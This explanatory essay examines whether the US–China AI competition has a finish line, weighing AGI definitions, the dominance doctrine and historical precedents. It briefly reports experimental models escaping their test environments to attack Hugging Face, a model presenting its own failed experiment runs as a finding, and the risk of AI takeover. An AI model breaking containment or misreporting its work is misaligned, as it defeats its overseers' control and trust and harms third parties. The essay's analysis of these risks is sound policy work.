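# Does the US–China AI Competition Have a Finish Line or a Winner-Take-All Prize?

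## What would it mean to win the AI race?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and company leaders describe the rivalry between the two countries as a race. The rivalry covers AI models, the chips and data centres that train and run them ("compute"), the electricity those data centres need, and the spread of AI through factories, offices and armies. An ordinary race has a finish line and usually a prize for whoever crosses it first. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether this competition has either. The answer matters for policy because a country that expects to win or lose everything at a single moment has reason to accept sacrifices and dangers that would make little sense in a contest with no end point.

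The Trump administration describes AI competition as a race to be won. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, it said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the plan's introduction, it compared the task with the space race and offered a "roadmap to victory". *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints the introduction with comments by the think tank's researchers. President Trump has since used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper that argues against racing.

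Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, takes the opposite view in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. Calling the competition a race, the company wrote, "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" on four fronts at once. Anthropic still asks Washington to tighten its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, and hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Both the company and the administration want the United States ahead, but they differ on what being ahead means.

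### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Nobody has an agreed test for it. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (July 2025), no two companies or experts share a definition of "smart", and nobody can say with confidence which of two current models is smarter. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers hold that it has already arrived. AGI is not much use as a finish line while observers disagree about whether it has been reached or is still twenty years away.

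Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI, which is then better at that research. If these improvements come fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in capability.

Two further terms describe what the leader gains. A first-mover advantage is a lead that comes from being early and may fade with time. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. People who talk about winning often conflate the two, though the second is far larger. When Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at an Axios event that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", he was describing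 a very large first-mover advantage, since selling infrastructure to the world doesn't require dominating it.

A finish line is a point after which the competition is over because the loser can no longer change the outcome. A winner-take-all prize is a gain that goes almost entirely to whoever is first. Either can exist without the other. For example, a new market can offer a winner-take-all prize without a finish line if one company takes nearly all of it and then loses it a decade later to a better product.

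### Four claims in one word

To say that a country will win by reaching AGI first is to make four claims:

1. There is a threshold, a level of AI capability that changes the contest in kind.
2. Crossing it first gives a decisive advantage.
3. The advantage lasts.
4. The advantage belongs to the nation, in the sense that its government can direct it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in what it calls the dominance doctrine expect one side to gain lasting power. In their view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research, so a shortage of human experts will no longer limit progress. The side with the better AI will then improve faster, and even a small lead will grow. The leader will use its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough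 to undo nuclear deterrence. It will then use force, or the threat of it, to stop every other AI programme, making its lead permanent.

The story is coherent, but any of its steps could fail. Crossing a real threshold first may settle very little. The moon landing, part of the administration's own comparison, was as clear a finish line as any competition between states has had, and the United States crossed it first. Axios notes that the United States and the Soviet Union then retreated from further human exploration of space for decades. Similarly, one side might be first to automate AI research and gain the equivalent of an extra year's progress, but find that this is not enough to disarm or coerce a nuclear power that crosses the same threshold a few months later.

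A decisive advantage can also be temporary, because Bostrom's term describes an ability, and a leader who never uses it loses it when the rival catches up. In the dominance doctrine, the lead becomes permanent because the leader acts on it. A government that did not act might have the power to dominate for eighteen months and then lose it. Some proponents hope for a gentler outcome. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues for the doctrine at length. He proposes that Washington wait until its victory is clear, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. But China would have little reason to agree if it expected to catch up by waiting, so the bargain also requires a lasting lead.

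A lasting advantage need not belong to a country. Private companies train the leading American models, and China's side is also made up of many competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Writers on the dominance doctrine often speak of "the first actor", which could equally describe a company, a faction inside a government, or the United States. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that "wins" may not remain internally stable.

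The strong thesis, that the first country to reach AGI wins the competition for good, requires all four claims to be true. If someone gives the threshold a 70% chance, and gives each later claim 70% assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole thesis has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. These figures are only illustrative, and multiplying them can mislead because the claims are not independent. An intelligence explosion abrupt enough to create a sharp threshold would also make a decisive and lasting lead more likely. At 90% for each step, the probability rises to about 66%. The strength of the thesis therefore depends heavily on how fast AI would improve itself, but even rapid improvement would not establish that the gains would belong to the nation.

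On a weaker view of winning, a country might pull ahead without crossing any threshold. It would gain what the research institute RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot realistically catch up.

### What the official statements commit their authors to

Compared with these four claims, the administration promised less in its action plan than its slogans suggest. In the plan's introduction, which CNAS reprints, it argued that the side with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain economically and militarily. This argument is about size, and a country could reach AGI first without having the largest ecosystem, or build the largest one after reaching AGI second. The introduction does not specify a level of capability or any condition under which the United States would have won.

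Winning by setting standards also depends on whether other countries adopt them. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, sees a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about their dependence on American cloud providers. Axios argues that differences of culture and language would keep the United States and its allies from simply switching to Chinese suppliers, even if Chinese AI pulled ahead. If both are right, a divided market looks more likely than a winner-take-all one.

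Other American bodies have come closer to naming a finish line. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission made AGI the explicit goal but gave no test for having reached it.

Anthropic's position is harder to place than its remark about finish lines suggests. The company argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that as AI takes over more of this research the loop will tighten, until the advantage becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". In Anthropic's view there is a high likelihood that people will look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. This drops the threshold and keeps something close to the claim that the advantage lasts. A lead that compounded without limit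 would end the competition in practice, whether or not anyone could name the day. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since the controls it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors.)

Chinese officials also speak of rivalry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). His phrase describes a contest over technology rather than a race to build a particular machine, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

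### The winner has to control its own AI

Every version of winning assumes that the winner controls what it has built. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine. People in both camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its operators could control it. If they could not, Rendall and colleagues write, the superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", the power at the top of the international order, and neither country would have won. Recent experience gives no reason to assume that developers will keep control. According to RTL Today, OpenAI reported in 2026 that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.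 Those models were not superintelligent, so the episode does not establish how a much stronger system would behave, but it happened at one of the companies on which an American victory would depend. Trump has said that winning would help address the technology's risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but by the dominance doctrine's own logic, a country must be able to control the technology before it can win.

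### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American models lead Chinese ones by several months. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The real lead may at times be larger, because these comparisons rest on models that outsiders can test. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

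In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Arena, a public leaderboard, gives models chess-style ratings based on people's votes between their answers. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists Anthropic there at 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba, the highest-placed Chinese company it names, at 1,449. Under the standard chess formula, a 54-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 58 times in 100. Estimates in percentages and in months can both be right, because a difference that many users would barely notice may still take months of work to close.

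The American lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. The gap in the compute that laboratories can use is smaller than the Huawei figures imply, because Chinese laboratories also use American chips, some of which they obtain through loopholes. But there is little doubt that the United States leads. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, likewise found an American lead of a few months in models and a commanding one in chips.

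China is stronger in energy and manufacturing. The Trump administration conceded in *America's AI Action Plan* that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that China had more than double the generating capacity of the United States. Fox News reported that Trump called this "WRONG" because every big American AI plant under construction would have its own power supply, but his reply was about future supply and did not refute the comparison. China is also the world's largest manufacturer. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the United States leads in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment ($285.9 billion), while China leads in scientific publications and robots.

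## Is there a point at which the competition would be over?

An American lead of several months would settle the competition only if the competition ended before China caught up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and note that there is no GDP race. No level of national income makes a country the winner. They think only a decisive strategic advantage could clearly serve as the goal in AI. Without one, the winner could not dominate the other countries, and they might eventually catch up. So whether the competition has a finish line depends on whether some level of AI capability brings such an advantage.

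### AGI as the line

People who talk about winning the competition usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, lists several meanings of the term, including human-level performance at all cognitive tasks, the automation of the most valuable human labour, and the capacity for original scientific discovery. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term" because definitions vary widely.

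The date AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that AGI was already here. They weighed the evidence in three tiers, according to Johnson's article for their university. The lowest tier is conversation good enough for a machine to pass for a human. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that leading models had reached the expert tier, and that AGI does not require the top one because few humans reach it either.

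Nine months later Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) whether Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His answer was "almost". The leading models had therefore crossed the line before February by one definition but were still short of it in November by another.

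Philosophers criticized the Nature argument in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. This matters little for a contest between states, since a machine that did the work of skilled scientists would add to a country's power whether or not it was intelligent. Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do but exclude those that need a body. His objection matters more to the contest because factories and armies need a lot of physical work.

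Chen and colleagues concede that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They also say that people can recognise clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary, such as humans and pocket calculators, so the lack of an exact threshold doesn't rule out a finish line. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a policy of racing to AGI, since a government could not tell when to stop accepting the risks of the race.

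### The capability-level argument

Even a precise test for AGI would not answer Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main argument. They call today's best AI capability level 1, its successor level 2, and so on. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level N the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. It is hard to see why a one-level lead would be enough. AI at level N may well be able to overpower a country that has only today's AI, but a country one level behind would have AI nearly as good at designing weapons, finding software flaws and planning a defence. The advantage may instead depend on the size of the lead, with level 30 decisive against level 15 but not against level 29.

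If distance is what counts, no level is a finish line. A leader at level 100 with a rival at level 99 would be no closer to victory than a leader at level 2 with a rival at level 1. The distance in levels is the follower's delay multiplied by the pace of progress. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese delay at seven months. If one new level arrived every month, China would be seven levels behind, less than half of the fifteen in the example. For the gap to reach fifteen with the same delay, levels would have to arrive more than twice as fast. All these numbers except the seven months are invented, but they show why people in this dispute keep coming back to the speed of progress.

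One weakness of the argument is that anyone can make a single step look harmless by dividing the levels finely enough. Small steps therefore don't prove that no large jump will occur. A new training method might carry a leader across ten levels before anyone else understood it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that a continuous path is plausible, and they call it an open question whether anyone could build a large enough lead.

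They also consider an intelligence explosion, which could quickly open a wide gap. They answer that such fast, incautious development makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That is a good reason to doubt that the leader would win, but not to think that the competition would continue, because an AI takeover would also end it.

Their doubts weaken the case for racing, but by less than it may first appear. They give rough scores to the outcomes for each country: 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race (after allowing for the dangers), and 0 for holding back while the rival races. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they then lower the score for racing alone to 3. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing still scores 1 against 0. On these numbers, racing is never the worse choice. Their conclusion that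 countries should not race therefore depends heavily on a further claim, that restraint, agreements and deterrence can keep the rival from racing.

### An endpoint borrowed from the Moon

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by the legal site Lawfare, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) trace the idea of a finish line to the word "race" itself. They argue that the metaphor suited the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon. They describe military AI development as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. Policymakers who adopt the metaphor seem to assume that one country will build a powerful system and gain enormous long-term influence. Arbel and Tokson reply that weapons invented in one country have historically spread to others able to build them, and that digital technology is even easier to copy.

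Arbel and Tokson see only one way to win permanently, by disabling the competitor for good. The leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability ever to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force lasting submission. Even destroying the ability to do research would require widespread damage followed by continual monitoring. They think officials who have this in mind should say so openly, since few people would understand "winning the race" to mean a war of domination.

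On their account, the competition could end through an act of war or coercion by a government, but not simply because a country reached a certain level of AI. Sam Roggeveen qualifies this in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He observes that the order in which countries got the atomic bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but that coming second or third seems to have mattered less in the Cold War. A country already fighting for survival may use a new weapon immediately. The United States and China are not at war, so a new capability would more likely become part of a long rivalry.

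### The milestones of 2026

American companies had reached human-level AI on the Nature definition by February 2026, but the competition continued as before. In November AI reached what looks like the top tier of Chen and colleagues' scale. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Less than a week later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

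The American companies have no clear leader among themselves either, since which model is ahead depends on the type of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

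Someone who expects AGI to end the competition can reply, with good evidence, that none of these systems was really AGI. Epoch AI built tests from its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

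The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the staff standard on any task. The tasks come from one research organisation with demanding standards, and a model could fail all of them and still transform a laboratory or a battlefield. But the results show that a model can be superb at part of a job and still be far from doing the whole job. Mollick found the same thing when he had Fable 5.2 recreate a famously difficult literature course. He and other AI models found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was joyless, and Fable did not detect this.

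Epoch had by then dropped one basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If AI takes over other work the same way, one task at a time, it will not pass human level on any particular day.

The year's events are therefore strong evidence that the milestones AI has already passed were not finish lines, but they don't tell us whether a milestone it has not reached could be one. If people decide after each milestone that it was not the real finish line because the competition continued, no evidence could count against the existence of one. Those who believe in a finish line need to specify it in advance.

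### Two thresholds that do not need AGI

The best reply to the sceptics is that the finish line need not be AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage could be the target of a race. One candidate is the point at which recursive self-improvement no longer needs human researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* calls automating AI research perhaps the field's most pivotal moment, and holds that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by doing it first. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, describes a stronger version, in which an AI past a certain level needs only weeks or hours to become superintelligent. Wang doubts the conclusion, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely unless the advantage were immediately decisive.

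On this view, the unevenness of AI's abilities is not reassuring, because a model could be excellent at AI research while still producing cluttered charts and dull courses. Improvement might therefore become self-sustaining before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

Smooth progress could also produce something close to a threshold. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes held back by their slowest part. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does its share 100 times faster than people, research as a whole speeds up less than fivefold when that share is 80%, about ninefold at 90%, and about fiftyfold at 99%. AI could therefore take over most of AI research with a comparatively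 small speedup, and the pace could then jump as the last human tasks disappeared. There would be no jump if the slowest part were something AI could not speed up, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

Arbel and Tokson expect such limits to hold. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that the final bottlenecks will probably be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. They conclude that unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. The case for a finish line depends on whether this forecast about growth rates is right.

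The other candidate is the ability to disable a rival, which is the exception Arbel and Tokson make. A specialised system, such as one built for cyberattacks, might have this ability while being far below human level at most work. Whether any AI could disarm a nuclear power is a much harder question. But this threshold would move, because the rival could strengthen its defences enough within months that the ability was no longer decisive.

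Arbel and Tokson also grant that superintelligence could bring "potentially enormous" strategic advantages, but they argue that building it before anyone can reliably align it with human goals would be extraordinarily reckless. They may well be right. That would be a reason not to race towards a finish line, but it doesn't settle whether one exists. *The AI Race Isn't Real* is more convincing about existing AI than about superintelligence.

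### What a real threshold would look like

There should be signs of self-sustaining AI improvement before it arrives. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The lowest ratings matter most because, by Amdahl's law, the least automated tasks limit how much the whole process can speed up. High ratings for coding would mean little if people still had to choose the experiments and judge the results, but high ratings on every task would be a serious warning. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

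Equal gains in capability would also take less and less time, even if a company's staff and compute grew no faster than before. One laboratory would begin to pull away from all the others, including its American rivals. A two-point margin on Epoch's index, with the order reversed in software engineering, does not look like the start of such a lead.

Governments' behaviour might show what they expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. If all three suddenly reversed, that would suggest that governments believed a threshold was close, though they could be mistaken.

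Outsiders would be less likely to notice that one country was close to being able to disable its rival, since the best evidence would come from secret military exercises and intelligence reports. They might also learn late about self-sustaining improvement, because the company that achieved it would see it first in its unreleased models and would have a strong commercial reason to keep quiet.

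## Have earlier technological leads ended a rivalry between great powers?

No AI system has yet given one great power control over another, so both sides of the dispute argue from earlier technologies. Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Others cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico or the 1991 Gulf War. These leads had very different results. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but its rivalry with the Soviet Union lasted another four decades. The Aztec capital fell about two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico.

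### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. Between those dates, only the United States could destroy a city with a single weapon. But it had very few of these weapons. The US Department of Energy puts the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

In May 1949 a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon completed the first systematic American study of whether an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union. The war plan called for attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent.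 It concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender and would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East before fuel shortages slowed them. The committee still wanted as many bombs as possible ready for early use, because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly.

According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), the atomic bomb gave Washington unparalleled international influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. That influence had limits even while the United States was the only country with the bomb, as the Soviet Union showed when it blockaded West Berlin in June 1948.

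Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. On this view, the monopoly was a decisive advantage that Washington chose not to use. The Harmon committee's estimates suggest that it was not decisive in 1949, but the stockpile was growing fast and reached 841 weapons in 1952. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb by then, it would have found an American threat much harder to resist. Some of that growth was a response to the Soviet test, however, so a longer monopoly might have meant a smaller stockpile. Four years was too short for a country that started with two bombs to gain a decisive advantage, but a longer monopoly might have been enough.

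American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that five days before the first Soviet test, analysts sent out a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. They counted on Western control of high-grade uranium ore and on export restrictions to slow the Soviets, who managed with ore that was often only 1 to 2 percent uranium. The CIA also had evidence that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, at least 70 times the rate of total American production. There was no non-nuclear use for so much calcium, but the analysts trusted their geological estimates instead.

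Captured German scientists, published American information, the certainty that a bomb could work and espionage all helped the Soviet programme. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that espionage is often estimated to have saved the programme one to two years. Even without spies, the monopoly would probably have lasted only five or six years.

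The Soviets caught up faster with later weapons. Ord's dates put their first fusion bomb test one year after the Americans', or three years after if only a "true" fusion bomb counts. His dates also put their intercontinental missiles one year behind the Americans'. Norris (2013) concludes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, so the United States could neither keep its superiority nor exploit it. The rivalry ended in 1991 when the Soviet Union collapsed politically and economically, while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

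### Britain's industrial lead and Ding's theory

Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly, though it is harder to measure. Britain began mechanising its industry in the late eighteenth century and stayed ahead for most of the nineteenth. The lead helped pay for the world's strongest navy and a vast empire, but it didn't stop the United States from overtaking Britain by the end of the century.

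The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that invention matters less in such cases than most people think. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he says that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals do. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other technologies. Ding opposes an older theory, in which a country becomes powerful by dominating a few new "leading sectors" such as textiles or chemicals. He thinks a country's ability to spread a technology depends mainly on education and training that produce a broad base of competent engineers, and less on a few brilliant inventors.

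Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held night lectures and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanisation spread well beyond any one industry. Later in the nineteenth century, Germany made celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and according to the leading-sector theory it should have overtaken the United States. It did not, because computers spread more widely through the American economy and brought a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding also tests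 his theory statistically on a larger group of countries, using data on software engineering training and computer use.

The British case is weak evidence for choosing between the theories because Britain led in both invention and use. Germany and Japan are more useful, since each led in important new industries without becoming the leading economy. David Kang, one of the reviewers, instead thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was so much smaller than America's. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, since its GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. But Kang's objection also has some force for Britain, since a far larger country overtook it.

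Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, complains that the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that these technologies take decades to raise productivity, much longer than politicians plan for. Ding answers that researchers have started to use patents to identify such technologies early. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want him to specify beforehand which institutions spread technology well, so that he doesn't infer good institutions from the spread itself. Ding concedes that he has not specified them.

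Ding's evidence is still a good reason to doubt that the first country to invent a technology takes most of the gains, but it does not rule out a large prize for the country that uses the technology best. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, so on his theory it could come out ahead even if Chinese laboratories matched every American model.

### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

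The Spanish conquests are a much better precedent for a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence could overpower others as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, which their opponents lacked. Inca forces later fought better against cavalry, but by then they had lost most of their empire. Spain ruled both regions for nearly three centuries.

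Technology was only part of the reason the Spanish defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large share of its people, including the emperor. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor's father too, and Pizarro arrived at the end of the civil war that followed. Most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan came from Tlaxcala and other indigenous states that wanted to be free of the Aztecs. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* examines Aztec hegemony and defection from it. It also describes how Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war, which is a reason for caution about their accounts of the victory.

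Supporters of the analogy can point to the Portuguese, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same decades. Disease gave them no comparable help and many of their opponents had guns, but they did well with a modest advantage in ships, experience and strategy. By analogy, a country whose AI was somewhat better at planning and diplomacy might turn its rival's allies against it without a miraculous weapon. The example does show that a small advantage can be enough, but the Portuguese took ports and sea lanes, and the great land empires of Asia survived them.

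A more serious problem with the analogy is that Spain and the Aztecs had not been rivals. The Aztecs had never seen a horse or a gun, and they had only two years to learn how to fight against them. Japan had more time after American warships arrived in 1853. It imported Western technology, built a modern army and navy, and defeated Russia in 1905. China's position in AI today is much closer to Japan's than to the Aztecs', because Chinese companies already build similar systems and are only months behind American ones. The comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues also assumes that only one side has the technology, which would be true only briefly with a lead of a few months.

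### The Gulf War

In the Gulf War, the weaker side knew roughly what it was facing. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the war in *Situational Awareness* to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defences, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust.

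The lead was enormous in battle, but its political results were limited. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States invaded in 2003 and toppled him within weeks, but American troops then fought an insurgency for years.

Iraq was also a much weaker opponent than China. It had no nuclear weapons and no great-power ally willing to fight for it, and it bought most of its advanced weapons from abroad. Its army had endured more than five weeks of bombing before the ground war began. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could disable even a nuclear deterrent, but the Gulf War provides no evidence for that because Iraq didn't have one.

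Aschenbrenner's analogy also assumes that a short lead in AI would produce a much longer lead in military technology. He suggests that being one to three years ahead in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in 1991. For that to produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance roughly 7 to 30 times faster than normal. If the lead were only seven months, China's average delay, it would have to advance 34 to 51 times faster. Aschenbrenner does expect extreme acceleration, and he thinks that even a lead of months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. But the coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, and a country with 20 years' worth of new designs would still have to do both.

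### A technology that does its own research

People who believe in a decisive prize can accept most of this history and still say that AI will be different, because a lead would grow once AI did most AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes democracies could turn an AI lead into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of their dominance at the end of the Cold War.

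None of the earlier technologies worked this way. An atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb. Machine tools come closer, because factories use them to make more machine tools, as do steam engines, which pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. But improving them took engineers, whom other countries could train or hire. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so could drive its own spread. If it did, a shortage of trained people would hold a country back less, and the decades of delay in Ding's cases might shrink to years.

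Judging by the nuclear monopoly may also lead us to underestimate the value of a lead in AI. A few bombs that can reach a rival's cities give a country much of the protection that thousands would, so the Soviet Union did not need to match the American stockpile for its own bombs to matter. An AI system one generation behind might offer no such protection against a better one.

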